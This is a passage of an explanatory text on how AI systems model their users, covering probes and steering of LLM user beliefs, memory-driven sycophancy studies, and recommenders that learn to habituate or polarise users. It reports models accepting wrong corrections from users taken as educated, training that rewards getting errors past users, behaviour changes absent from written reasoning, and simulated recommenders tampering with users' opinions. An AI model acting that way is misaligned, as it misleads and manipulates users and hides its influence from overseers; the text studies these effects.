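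A user model can also reveal things about its user to other people. In Jameson's example, a person is discussing an on-screen document with a colleague when a news agent displays a headline about a new medication. The agent has correctly inferred that the person is interested in a medical condition, and now the colleague can infer it too. Jameson suggests that designers collect less data, show users what the system has inferred, and perhaps delete personal information after two weeks.

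Among the side effects, Lumière's designers worried most about poor timing, and several of Horvitz's twelve principles address it. A system should consider what the user is attending to before it interrupts, make its services easy to start and dismiss, and limit the harm from a wrong guess. These measures help any system whose reward accounts for the burden on the user. They lower the score of the system that earns 1 for each accepted offer, because that score drops whenever a user moves the slider towards "bother me less". A team that tuned its design to that score would have a reason to move the slider from the help window to somewhere three menus deep.

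## How language models infer who they are talking to

Grundy, Lumière and older chatbots had user models because somebody wrote them. *Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) describes dialogue systems with a separate component that extracted facts about the user from the conversation and stored them. A large language model, the kind of network behind current chatbots, has no such component but still makes assumptions about its users. In an example from *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025), someone mentions the Eiffel Tower and later asks for the exchange rate with the US dollar, and the chatbot gives the rate for the euro.

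This ability comes from the first stage of training, in which the network learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. Its penalty for each prediction is −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. Suppose, with invented figures, that half the writers are British and half American, that the British write "trousers" 90% of the time and the Americans write "pants" 90% of the time, and that these are the only two options. A network that ignores who is writing can do no better than give each word 50%, for an average penalty of 1 bit. If it can tell the writer's nationality from earlier spellings, it can give the likelier word 90%, which lowers the average penalty to 0.47 bits. Training adjusts the network to reduce its penalties, so it favours internal calculations that track nationality, age, profession, mood and anything else that affects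 what people write next.

Developers then usually train the model on people's ratings of its answers, which adds a second pressure. Choi and colleagues argue that a model scores better if it can estimate what the rater knows and likes. It can use that estimate to explain something at the right level, or to get an error past someone who won't notice it. Feedback training may reward getting errors past users most when those users are easiest to mislead. Choi and colleagues' rule of thumb is that personalisation is probably legitimate if a fully informed user would endorse it.

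### Reading the guess

As a language model processes a conversation, each of its layers turns each word into a long list of numbers called *activations*. In a model with around 8 billion parameters, the list typically has 4,096 entries, and none of them is labelled "age". A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that tries to recover a trait from the list. For a trait with two values it computes

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₄₀₉₆h₄₀₉₆ + b

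where the *h*'s are the activations. Researchers fit the weights *w* and the constant *b* on conversations for which they already have the answer, so that a positive score means, say, "went to university". A probe can only add up weighted numbers, so if it works, the network must hold the trait in a fairly accessible form.

Much of the later work builds on a 2024 study by Yida Chen and colleagues. They trained probes on Llama-2-13b-chat, an open model from Meta, to read its estimates of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. A dashboard next to the chat showed these estimates and let people change them. People who tried the dashboard appreciated it and became more aware of biased behaviour as a result. The study's weak point was its training conversations, which another language model wrote after being told which traits the user should have. Neplenbroek and colleagues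 object that the traits therefore came through mostly as that model's stereotypes. A probe could do well on such data by recognising stereotypes, such as that of an old man.

Probes that score well on artificial data can do much worse on other data. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained probes on messages that opened with a cue about the user. On similar messages, the probes scored 0.98 or 0.99 on macro-F1, a measure that counts every group equally and has a maximum of 1. They scored between 0.39 and 0.43 on conversations without planted cues, while probes trained on such conversations scored about 0.7 on them. Some of the drop may be due to a change in what counted as correct, because without a cue the right answer was whatever the model chose when asked a multiple-choice question about the user.

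A model's behaviour depends on what it assumes about the user, even if the assumption is false. Choi and colleagues identify these assumptions by asking the model follow-up questions whose answers depend on them. If the model is asked where to renew a driving licence and names an office in Tokyo, it has assumed that the user lives in Japan. They call this a *revealed belief*, and they trained a second language model, a decoder, to report such beliefs from the first model's activations. They tested the decoder on Llama 3.1 8B's beliefs about users' gender in real conversations. The decoder matched the model's revealed belief 73% of the time and the user's actual gender 61% of the time. Simply asking the model matched the user's actual gender 56% of the time.

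A model's assumption about the user also depends on the question. When Choi and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 models to write a story about the user, the main character was almost always female. Holmov and colleagues averaged the representations of thousands of users in three models, including Llama 3.1 8B, and the average user came out as male, European, middle-income and apolitical, though with fairly low confidence. This average user resembles Grundy's "any person" stereotype, except that nobody chose its values. Saying that a model "thinks the user is a woman" is shorthand for how it responds to one kind of prompt.

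### Changing the guess

To find out whether a guess affects the answers, researchers change it and see what happens. In the commonest method, they average the activations over conversations with each of two groups, subtract one average from the other, and add a multiple of the difference while the model is working:

h′ = h + α(μ_educated − μ_uneducated)

This is called *steering*, and *α* sets its strength. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) notes that it is unclear precisely why such a simple addition works, but it often does. When Chen and colleagues steered Llama towards treating the user as poor, it planned cheaper trips.

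A poor user might want cheaper trips, but a forum post, *Llama will abandon a correct answer if it thinks you're educated*, reports a case where the user's background should make no difference. Llama-2-13b-chat correctly answers a school arithmetic problem, and the user replies, without giving a reason, that he is quite sure the answer is something else. The experiment ran 1,000 such problems with the model steered towards an educated user, towards an uneducated one, in a random direction, or not at all. In a follow-up pilot, the model had made the mistake and the user was right.

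| Steering | Accepts a wrong correction | Accepts a right correction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 86% |
| Towards "educated" | 97% | 99.5% |
| Towards "uneducated" | 39% | 64% |
| Random direction | no change | 85% |

Without steering, the model was 24 percentage points more likely to accept a right correction than a wrong one. When it was steered to treat the user as educated, the gap shrank to 2.5 points, and it accepted almost any correction. When it was steered to treat the user as uneducated, the gap was 25 points, about the same as without steering. The model rejected more corrections but was no better at telling right ones from wrong ones, so users it classed as uneducated had a harder time getting its mistakes fixed.

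One reader of the post replied that a coding assistant should defer more to a skilled programmer than to a novice. That seems right when a claim is hard to check, but here the model could have redone the sum. It showed no sign of doing so, since its concessions were shortest in the condition where it conceded most. The post describes a result from one old model on one task, and newer models may well behave differently.

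### What a probe does not show

A probe can detect a user's trait in activations that don't affect the model's answer. Suppose two activations, *h₁* and *h₂*, both rise when someone writes like a graduate, but the later layers use only *h₁*, which controls how technical the answer is. A probe that reads *h₂* might identify the user's education correctly 95% of the time, but a researcher could set *h₂* to any value without changing the answer.

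Holmov and colleagues found a gap between reading a user's traits from a model's activations and steering the model's answers about that user. They compressed the activations from a conversation into 128 numbers and passed these to a copy of the model that had not seen the conversation. They trained the compression until the copy answered multiple-choice questions about the user much as the original did, so the numbers had to carry information in a form the model could use. Probes read traits about equally well from the 128 numbers and the full activations, within 4%. However, in Llama 3.1 8B, steering with a direction taken from the full activations changed the model's answer about the user only 21% of the time, not much more than the 13% for a random direction. A direction taken from the compressed numbers changed it 78% of the time.

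Steering has its own weaknesses as evidence. Changing one trait can change others. When Holmov and colleagues changed one trait in Llama, the answers about the other twelve also changed 37% of the time on average. So if steering towards "educated" changes the advice, the cause may be something else that changed with it. The model may also use a trait even when an attempt to steer it fails, because it may hold the trait in several places. Choi and colleagues could often read a trait from a single middle layer, but had to work with all the layers at once to change behaviour reliably.

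Most of these tests also measure what the model says about the user when asked, rather than how it treats the user. Fewer results concern treatment. They include the arithmetic experiment and a finding by Holmov and colleagues that a model's estimate of a user's intent affects whether it refuses a harmful request.

### When the guess overrides the user

When a recommendation failed, Grundy asked the user about each of its reasons and could trace a bad guess to the stereotype that produced it. A language model has no record of what produced its guesses, and it may continue to guess a user's traits after the user has stated them.

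Neplenbroek and colleagues tested this by running 14,000 conversations built from templates on three open models, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B. In each conversation, the simulated user introduced themselves, with or without stating a trait ("I am a 16-year-old"), and then asked for six pieces of advice about food, drinks, hobbies or character traits. The topics were neutral or stereotypical of some group. The researchers tracked the model's guess about the user with probes, with the probability it gave to each group's name, and with questions such as "What is my race?"

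On neutral topics, all three models largely retained what the user had told them, though the probes' accuracy on age in OLMo fell to 67% by the end. When users had said nothing about themselves, all three models inferred traits from stereotypical topics, especially gender and race. Sometimes the models followed the stereotype even when the user had explicitly said otherwise. In one conversation, a user said he was a man and then talked about clothing design, and Gemma took him for a woman. All three models made some such errors about gender. The researchers could correct these errors by steering the activations towards the identity the user had stated.

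These guesses matter more if they make the answers worse. Neplenbroek and colleagues cite evidence that models give longer and more detailed responses to users they take for men than to users they take for women. They also cite evidence that neighbourhood and college recommendations are further from where people actually live and study when the user is Black than when the user is white. But such findings depend partly on how experimenters signal the user's group. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) compared six common signals, such as names and outright statements, across seven models and four writing and advice tasks. Results mostly agreed across signals, but responses varied enough that changing the signal could change whether a model appeared to treat two groups differently. A bias that appears only when users state their race in the first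 line may rarely affect real users, who seldom do that.

### Names, files and stored memories

Some software tells the model who the user is. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, puts the e-mail address of the user's account into the model's *context*, the text it works from when it answers. *User awareness in frontier models* (Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues) tested Claude models with 280 user identities supplied this way, each with a short memory file, on tasks where the user's identity should not have mattered. When the user was a well-known AI figure, Claude's reported confidence that it would act as it had just said it would was 1.4 percentage points lower on average. The drop was 5 points for Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, and Claude was also 7.3 points less likely to treat her borderline requests as suspicious.

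Of 24 models from six families, 22 reported lower confidence to her than to ordinary users. The average effects are small, and Zhong and colleagues don't regard them as obviously harmful, but they worry that the models rarely mention the user in their written reasoning. Claude mentioned the user in under 1% of trials in the main experiment, so someone checking its reasoning would have missed the effect.

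Chatbots that remember users between conversations also use the context to infer who they are talking to. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) describes three steps that memory systems share: extracting short snippets from a conversation, retrieving those that seem relevant to a new one, and formatting and inserting them into the context. For example, when a woman asks for help with a training plan and mentions that she used to be a nurse, the system saves "former nurse" and "running a half marathon in May". The network itself doesn't change, but when she asks about a sore knee a month later, the system places both snippets above her question, and the model answers as though she had just typed them.

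In principle, people can inspect this part of the user model. A snippet is a readable sentence that someone can correct or delete, whereas an activation is one of thousands of unlabelled numbers. Claude Code, for example, keeps its memories in text files. But Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) write in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* that it remains unclear how most commercial chatbots extract details from past conversations and feed them back. They also note that some assistants use data from outside the chat. Google's Gemini could draw on a user's search history, they write, and Meta's assistant used data from Facebook and Instagram.

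Hiding the stored record of a user doesn't keep it private, because the assistant's choices can reveal what it contains. *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) presents UMPeek, a method that recovers the stored information from those choices, using follow-up questions when one answer is ambiguous. A single headline from Jameson's news agent revealed information about its user to a colleague, and UMPeek exploits the same kind of leak systematically. Defences that weakened the effect of the stored information could make it harder to recover, but could also remove the useful personalisation.

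### What a profile does to advice

Jain and colleagues ran the most realistic test so far of whether such context makes a chatbot more sycophantic. For two weeks, 38 American students used a chatbot based on GPT 4.1 Mini for whatever they would normally ask, averaging 90 queries each. The researchers then took ten posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, using only posts where the forum had decided that they had. They rewrote these as questions that any student might ask and put them to five models. An answer counted as sycophantic if it gave no hint that the user had done something wrong. GPT-4o classified the answers, matching the majority of three human annotators 81.5% of the time.

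Each model answered with no context, with two weeks of a student's conversations, and with a memory profile condensed from those conversations. The first column of figures shows the share of sycophantic answers without context, and the other columns show the estimated changes from that share in percentage points.

| Model | No context | With conversations | With memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
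| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | no significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

With a profile, Gemini went from siding with the user in under a third of cases to roughly three quarters. The data don't support the conclusion that the models worked out what each student wanted to hear. Students rated how well two of the models, Claude and GPT 4.1 Mini, described their personality, and these models were not significantly more sycophantic towards the students they described better. Three of the models also became more sycophantic, by 5 to 15 points, when the context consisted of ChatGPT-generated conversations about factual questions and writing tasks that contained nothing about the student.

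The memory profile also came with an instruction to personalise the answer, and Jain and colleagues suggest that this instruction may matter more than the profile's contents. One way to check is to give the model the wrong person's profile. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) compares no profile, the right profile, and a profile chosen to be as different as possible from the right one.

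A second experiment did find that knowing the user had an effect. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini each explained policies on ten political topics, with and without a student's conversations as context, and the students rated on a four-point scale how closely each explanation matched their views. Context alone made no significant difference. But when a model had inferred the student's politics very accurately, its explanations scored about a quarter to half a point higher than when it could infer nothing. So a model needs some idea of a user's politics to slant an explanation towards them, though it may not need a user model to flatter the user.

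The study covered only students at American colleges and models from 2025, and the researchers built the memory profiles themselves because they had no access to the commercial versions. Llama 4 Scout produced gibberish with 38% of the students' conversations. The researchers excluded these, so its +25 comes from the other 62%. The result for GPT 5.1 is encouraging because it suggests that a model can receive a profile without becoming more agreeable, but ten scenarios are too few to show that this holds in general.

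Other researchers have studied how stored memories lead to bad answers. *PersistBench* (2026) pairs neutral, open-ended questions with strongly biased user profiles, and finds that the model may repeat a belief the user once stated, validate something tied to the user's identity, or defer to expertise the user has claimed. The former nurse could meet this deference if she had once told the chatbot that sore knees never need rest. *OP-Bench* (2026) also includes cases where the model accepts a "memory" that is not in its store. Because these tests use profiles and questions designed to invite agreement, they are better at finding failures than at estimating how often ordinary users encounter them.

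Memory can also make a single mistake last. If an assistant agrees with a user that sore knees never need rest and saves this as a fact, the error will come back as context the next time the user asks. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) calls for tests of filters on what an assistant may save, measuring both how much sycophancy the filters remove and how much useful personalisation they keep.

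### What a user's traits should change

Few of these studies measure how useful personalisation is. Jain and colleagues chose scenarios in which agreeing with the user was a mistake, so their figures can't show whether the same profiles would have improved a recipe or a revision plan. People seem to benefit from personalisation. For example, a visitor to Paris needs prices in euros, and a child needs a different explanation of inflation than an economist does. The evidence doesn't show whether the harm or the benefit is larger.

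A fact about the user can reasonably affect which information is relevant and how to explain it, but it shouldn't affect which answer to a factual question is correct. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) tests a similar distinction by checking whether an assistant can tell when to use a retrieved memory and when to ignore it, limit its influence or update it. The distinction is harder to apply to personal advice. If a man asks a chatbot whether he was wrong to shout at his sister, and it remembers that his father died last month, that should probably change its tone and perhaps slightly change its verdict.

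Users could set some of these limits themselves if they saw what the system assumed about them. Jain and colleagues suggest that chatbots display the memory profile at the top of the conversation, indicate which details shaped an answer, and let people turn personalisation down. These changes would cover the stored profile, but someone who deletes "beginner" from it may still write like a beginner, and the model can make the same guess from her next message. A dashboard like Chen and colleagues' would show that guess too, but it needs access to the model's activations, which only the company has for most commercial chatbots.

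But correcting the model's guess about a user won't always help the user. Suppose a graduate sees on the dashboard that Llama-2-13b-chat has classified her as uneducated, and she corrects it. If that works like the steering in the arithmetic experiment, the chatbot will now accept nearly all her valid corrections, but also 97% of her wrong ones.

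## Why rewarding a system for user reactions can pay it to change the user

Using a system can change people, and a system rewarded for their reactions can sometimes get more reward by changing a person than by serving her as she is. The user models described so far are mostly attempts to find out what someone is like, as though that didn't depend on the system.

### A user who can be habituated

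This example uses invented numbers. In each round, a recommender shows a user one item, either useful or bait, and receives a reward of 1 if she clicks. The first bait item she sees permanently habituates her, whether or not she clicks it. The table gives her chance of clicking.

| User's state | Useful item | Bait item |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Habituated | 0.2 | 0.9 |

The recommender weighs later clicks with a *discount factor*, γ, a number between 0 and 1 by which it multiplies a reward once for each round of delay. With γ = 0.9, a click now counts as 1, a click in the next round as 0.9, and one in the round after that as 0.81. If the recommender always serves useful items to an ordinary user, the expected total is

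0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.9² × 0.5 + … = 0.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 5

If it always serves bait, she clicks the first item with probability 0.4 and every later one with probability 0.9:

0.4 + 0.9 × 0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = 0.4 + 8.1 = 8.5

So bait wins easily. It loses 0.1 of a click in the first round and gains 0.4 of a click in every round after that. For any γ, this is worth doing if

0.4 × γ / (1 − γ) > 0.1

which holds whenever γ is above 0.2. A recommender that gives the next round even a quarter of the weight of this one does better by habituating her. It doesn't need a concept of habituation, only fairly accurate estimates of how many clicks each choice leads to in the long run.

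A myopic recommender, with a γ of 0, starts with useful items because the user clicks on them 50% of the time, compared with 40% for bait. But a learning system has to explore, which means occasionally trying an item that looks worse in case its estimates are wrong. Suppose it picks at random in one round out of ten, and so shows bait in one round out of twenty. After 50 rounds, there is a 92% chance that the user has seen at least one bait item. Her click rate on useful items then falls from 50% to 20%. Once the recommender's estimate for useful items drops below its estimate for bait, it switches to bait, finds that she clicks 90% of the time, and keeps showing it. She ends up with the same feed, even though the recommender never gave up a click in order to change her.

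The far-sighted recommender has an incentive to habituate the user only under three conditions. First, the items it shows must be able to change her. If she can't be habituated, useful items always earn more reward. Second, the reward must depend on the state she ends up in. If it came from a fixed standard, such as how she would have rated each item on her first day, habituating her wouldn't increase it. Third, training must credit the system's choices with the later clicks they cause, which doesn't happen when γ is 0. Since developers set γ, making the system myopic looks like the easiest way to remove the incentive.

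### Incentives that training can reveal

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, consider a recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks. It can raise its score by predicting better or by making its users easier to predict. The paper calls the second effect *auto-induced distributional shift*, a change that a system causes in the distribution of its own inputs. A recommender can cause this shift by changing who uses it, for example by driving away people whose clicks are hard to predict, or by changing what a given person clicks on. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of such effects, calls them "performative drift" and makes the same distinction. The shift can be harmless or even intended, as when a collision alarm prevents the crash it predicted.

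An incentive can be *present* without affecting what a system learns. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive *revealed* to a learner if, given enough capacity and training, the learner would come to act on it more often than chance, and *hidden* otherwise. In the worked example, the incentive to habituate the user is present for both recommenders but hidden from the myopic one. Developers may unknowingly rely on an incentive staying hidden, then reveal it by changing something else.

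To test this, they built environments so simple that a learner could be expected to act on any incentive revealed to it. In one of them, the learner plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move, with these rewards:

| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Whatever the learner did in the previous round, cooperating lowers its reward by 0.5 in this round and raises it by 1 in the next. Like the first bait item, cooperating therefore gives up some reward now for a better future state. A learner with a discount factor of 0 should always defect, which is what the designers want in this test.

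Ordinary myopic learners almost always did so. Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, a tuning method that trains many learners in parallel and, at intervals, replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of learners from the best fifth. The reward was the same and each learner was still myopic, but in large populations they often came to cooperate. One reason is that the copying step selects over a longer period than any single learner considers, so it favours learners that are benefiting from earlier cooperation. But cooperation also appeared when copying happened after every round. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated in the last round too, so it tends to be benefiting from that when the learners are compared.

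This correlation can mislead even a single learner. *Q-learning* is a form of reinforcement learning that estimates the value of each action and usually takes the one with the highest estimate. Such a learner mostly repeats its last action, so it usually cooperates after cooperating, for a reward of 0, and defects after defecting, for a reward of −0.5. Cooperating can then look as good as defecting, although defecting gives 0.5 more reward in either row of the table. With a discount factor of 0, 10 of 30 runs ended up cooperating most of the time. This required a contrived start, with an artificial memory of one bad defection and a fixed opening state. Without something of that kind, the learner always learned to defect.

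A recommender could make the same mistake with less contrived data. Suppose the recommender in the worked example pools its records across many users without noting who is habituated. People who have been getting bait click it 90% of the time, while people who have been getting useful items click them 50% of the time. Bait therefore has a much higher click rate in the pooled records, although any ordinary user is less likely to click bait than a useful item. A myopic system that relied on these rates would serve bait to everyone.

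Companies also select among systems themselves. If a team tests several versions of a myopic recommender and keeps the one with the best figures after two months, it favours versions that changed their users profitably, whatever discount factor they use.

Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news service with ten types of reader and ten types of article. When the service puts an article at the top for a reader, readers of that type become more interested in its topic, and the more they like the article, the more likely they are to return. They trained a small neural network to predict clicks, with and without population-based training. With population-based training, accuracy improved faster, but the readership and its interests also changed faster, and the interests changed more overall. Within a few hundred rounds, typically only one type of reader remained.

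The researchers built the shift into this environment, so they showed only that the training method can make it larger. Population-based training did so only for learners with an accuracy above 60%. Below that level, it caused less shift than ordinary training, perhaps because weak learners couldn't find the opportunity. Rotating learners among copies of the environment, so that none benefits from its own earlier actions, mostly restored myopic behaviour in the simple tests but did not help in the news service.

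### Learning to polarise a simulated reader

Unlike the learners that Krueger and colleagues studied, the recommender in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) is meant to look ahead. The paper starts from the fact that a recommender records clicks but not the reasons for them. Someone who clicked three articles about student politics out of interest is more likely to click one about federal politics than someone who clicked them because his friends are in the photos.

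The articles a user reads can change her opinions, which don't appear in the record but affect her later clicks. A recommendation can therefore affect later reward by changing the user's opinions. Kasirzadeh and Evans call it *user tampering* when a system increases its reward this way. By their definition, a system exploits user tampering if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what it would have recommended after the same training in a world where recommendations didn't affect preferences.

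In their simulation, a recommender shows a user 30 political articles, one at a time, from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source, and earns 1 for each click. There are five users:

| User | Clicks left-wing articles | Clicks centrist articles | Clicks right-wing articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| Moderate left | 30% | 25% | 10% |
| Centrist | 20% | 40% | 20% |
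| Moderate right | 10% | 25% | 30% |
| Strong right | 10% | 10% | 40% |

These are starting values. Whenever a left-wing user gets a right-wing article, her chance of clicking left-wing articles rises by a random factor, up to 75%, and the reverse applies to right-wing users. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule loosely on research by Bail and colleagues (2018), who found that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarisation. The recommender has no access to the rule or the users' politics. It records only how many articles it has shown from each source and how many the user clicked. Kasirzadeh and Evans trained it by Q-learning with a discount factor of 0.999. They used a basic version that keeps a separate estimate for each situation, because it provably converges towards the best policy.

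The recommender learned a strategy with three phases. With a left-wing user, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session showing centrist and left-wing articles, which revealed her politics. In the second quarter it showed mostly right-wing articles, which she rarely clicked. In the second half it showed mostly left-wing articles, which she had become much keener on. It used the same strategy on right-wing users, with left and right swapped. The centrist, whom nothing in the simulation could change, got centrist articles. The recommender followed the same phases with four users it had not been trained on.

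The system built no explicit model of anyone's opinions, but its opening phase served the same purpose as a user model. It had to detect which way a user leaned before it could identify which articles would polarise her.

Whether this strategy gets more clicks depends on how easily users change. Suppose each opposing article raises the strong left user's chance of clicking left-wing articles by 10% of its current value (an invented figure). Without tampering, 30 left-wing articles would get 30 × 0.4 = 12 clicks. With tampering, seven right-wing articles would get 0.7 clicks and raise her chance from 40% to the limit of 75%. The remaining 23 left-wing articles would then get about 17 clicks, for a total of about 18. But if each opposing article raised her chance by only 3%, it would reach 49% and the total would be about 12, the same as without tampering.

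Kasirzadeh and Evans also tried a crude policy that recommends at random for the first third of the session and then sticks with whichever source has done best. It earned similar rewards. They see this as a further reason for concern, because training repeatedly produced tampering even though a safer policy was almost as good. The similar rewards also suggest that tampering gained little in this environment. The crude policy still influences the user, since about three of its ten random articles come from the opposing side.

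### When looking further ahead helps

In these examples, looking further ahead makes a system more likely to change its users, which suggests keeping it short-sighted. But other researchers have given examples where harmful influence is worthwhile even for a system that looks only one step ahead. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, explain how both kinds of example can be right. In their formal model, the user has a *cognitive state*, θ, that can change. It includes everything that affects how she evaluates the system's actions, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each action changes the outside world and may also change θ.

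In this model, a system influences the user if θ develops differently from how it would have developed had the system done nothing. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that is best under that objective influences her. Recommenders that learn by reinforcement usually maximise what Carroll and colleagues call *real-time reward*, in which the user judges each action according to her state at that moment:

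R_θ₀(a₀) + R_θ₁(a₁) + R_θ₂(a₂) + …

Here *a₀* is the first action and *θ₀* is the user's state when it happens. Suppose the system can move her from one state to another but not back, and the average reward per round after the move is higher than any policy could achieve without it. Carroll and colleagues prove that maximising real-time reward then creates an incentive to move her, provided the system plans far enough ahead. The worked example meets these conditions, since the average reward per round is 0.9 after the move and at most 0.5 without it. Even over two rounds without discounting, bait earns 0.4 + 0.9 = 1.3, while useful items earn 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.

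A system's *horizon* is the number of rounds it plans for. A longer horizon allows influence that takes many steps, and it gives the system time to recover the reward it gave up while changing the user. But it also makes the system count later losses that a system with a shorter horizon would ignore, which can remove an incentive to change the user.

Clickbait may reduce later clicks. Suppose a new user clicks bait with probability 0.6, but then stops trusting the site and clicks everything with probability 0.3 (these numbers are invented too). Until she sees bait, she clicks useful items with probability 0.5. A myopic recommender serves bait. For a recommender with γ = 0.9, useful items are worth 5 expected discounted clicks and bait is worth 0.6 + 2.7 = 3.3, so it serves useful items. According to Carroll and colleagues, avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer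 horizons.

Looking further ahead can also help some users at the expense of others. *Modeling Churn in Recommender Systems with Aggregated Preferences* (2025) has an example with two equally common types of user, who stay for as long as the recommendations please them. Action films, say, please the first type 95% of the time and the second type 10% of the time, while comedies please the first type 79% of the time and the second type 81%. A recommender that considers only the next recommendation shows comedies, and users get an average of 4.01 recommendations they like before leaving. The best long-term policy is to show only action films, which raises the average to 9.55.

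The average hides a large difference between the two types. Under the long-term policy, the first type gets 19 pleasing recommendations instead of 3.8, and the second gets 0.1 instead of 4.3. Most of the second type leave after one film, and the users who remain would give the service excellent ratings. The system produces the same change in the user base that Krueger and colleagues describe, without changing anyone's mind.

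### Which version of the user should count

Developers who replace real-time reward to avoid rewarding systems for changing people still face the question that the fitness tracker left open, which is whose standards count when a person's standards change. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she asks it to forget that and order her fast food. If the assistant obeys her first request, it overrides what she wants now. If its training rewards her eventual satisfaction, it may learn that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well.

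They compare eight objectives, which differ in whose judgement they use. The table applies these objectives to the worked example, using click probabilities to measure how much the user values an item in each state. This overstates the value of bait, but it keeps the arithmetic simple. "Doing nothing" means showing a plain list of useful items, which leaves an ordinary user unchanged.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | What an ordinary user gets | Main weakness |
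|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Hers at each moment | Bait | Rewards making her easier to please |
| Final reward | Hers at the end | Bait | Ignores what she wanted before |
| Initial reward | Hers at the start | Useful items | Locks in her first preferences |
| Natural shifts reward | Hers as it would have developed without the system | Useful items | Can't help her improve on that development |
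| Constrained real-time reward | Hers at each moment, but the system may not influence her | Useful items | May allow almost no action |
| Myopic reward | Hers now, ignoring all later rounds | Useful items, then bait if exploration habituates her | Misses long-term harm |
| Privileged reward | That of one version the designers consider correct | Depends on the version | Someone has to choose |
| ParetoUD | That of every version she could become | Useful items | May allow only doing nothing |

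Final reward is the most permissive. It favours bait even with a single round, because the habituated user values the bait item at 0.9 in retrospect, whereas an ordinary user would value a useful item at 0.5. Carroll and colleagues consider the usual way of training chatbots on people's ratings to be similar, since raters judge an answer after reading it.

A system that maximises initial reward can still change the user as a side effect, even though it gains nothing by changing the preferences it works from. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy, but he would hate it if he became one. An assistant that maximises his initial reward pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, however miserable he is.

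ParetoUD is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. UD stands for "unambiguously desirable", meaning that every possible version of the user likes the policy at least as much as the system doing nothing. Among the policies that pass this test, the system picks one it can't improve for one version without making it worse for another. In the worked example, the ordinary user prefers useful items, so a policy of showing bait fails the test. However, the test also forbids any change that even one version would reject, including many that people are later grateful for.

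Five of the eight objectives reliably give the ordinary user useful items, if the designers choose her as the privileged version. But if another app has habituated her before she arrives, she can only be the habituated version, because in this example she can't change back. Every objective then favours bait, except privileged reward if the designers have decided that her earlier self was right. An objective that defers to the user's judgement is therefore also influenced by whatever has shaped that judgement, including other apps.

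Designers can't tell whether the change is good by looking more closely at the numbers, because the same numbers could fit a good change or a bad one. If the "bait" items were difficult novels, the worked example would be about a reader who didn't like them at first, came to love them, and lost interest in thrillers. Many people would call that a successful recommendation. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about an example in which a system turns a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. The influence can seem desirable if the same mathematics is given a different story.

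Carroll and colleagues conclude that developers face a trade-off between systems that do little and systems that embody someone's view of which changes are acceptable. That seems right for the eight objectives they examine, but these examples don't prove that every possible objective has the same problem, and they say only that a straightforward solution may not exist. They are cautiously optimistic because people often help each other acceptably without a theory of how to weigh a person's earlier and later selves. Real systems would have a harder task, because the model assumes that designers know exactly how a user's preferences change and what would have happened if the system had done nothing.

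### Do real users and recommenders fit the model?

These results come from simulated users whom researchers built to be changeable. A simulated reader becomes polarised because the code makes her so, and a learning system that finds this out has only discovered what the researchers put there. The simulations therefore show what a system may learn if users change in a certain way, but they don't estimate how much real users change.

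There is some evidence that people do change, though it falls well short of the simulations, in which one item permanently changes a user's taste. Krueger and colleagues cite experiments by Pennycook and colleagues in which seeing a false news story once made people more likely to believe it, unless it was extremely implausible. People can also resist. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models users who notice their opinions drifting and deliberately ignore some recommendations. In the long run, the recommendations no longer directly affect these users' opinions. This result is also theoretical, and the same paper cites evidence that people tend to follow even random recommendations closely.

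A second objection, which was largely true, is that deployed recommenders were mostly too short-sighted to have this incentive. *A Comprehensive Review on Harnessing Large Language Models* (2025) describes conventional recommenders as often learning from the immediate click alone, and calls this "reward myopia". A myopic system can still end up serving bait, as the worked example shows, but it has no incentive to give up clicks now to change someone. However, several companies have since reported live tests of systems that count later behaviour.

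*RecoMind* (2025) reports a test on 40 million users of a video platform. The test compared a policy trained by reinforcement learning, which counted rewards over a whole session, with one that chose whatever had the highest predicted immediate reward. Under the first policy, users watched 8.85% more videos and had 15.81% more "long watches", defined as those lasting at least ten seconds. The paper presents these as gains in satisfaction as well as engagement, but watching a video for ten seconds is weak evidence of satisfaction.

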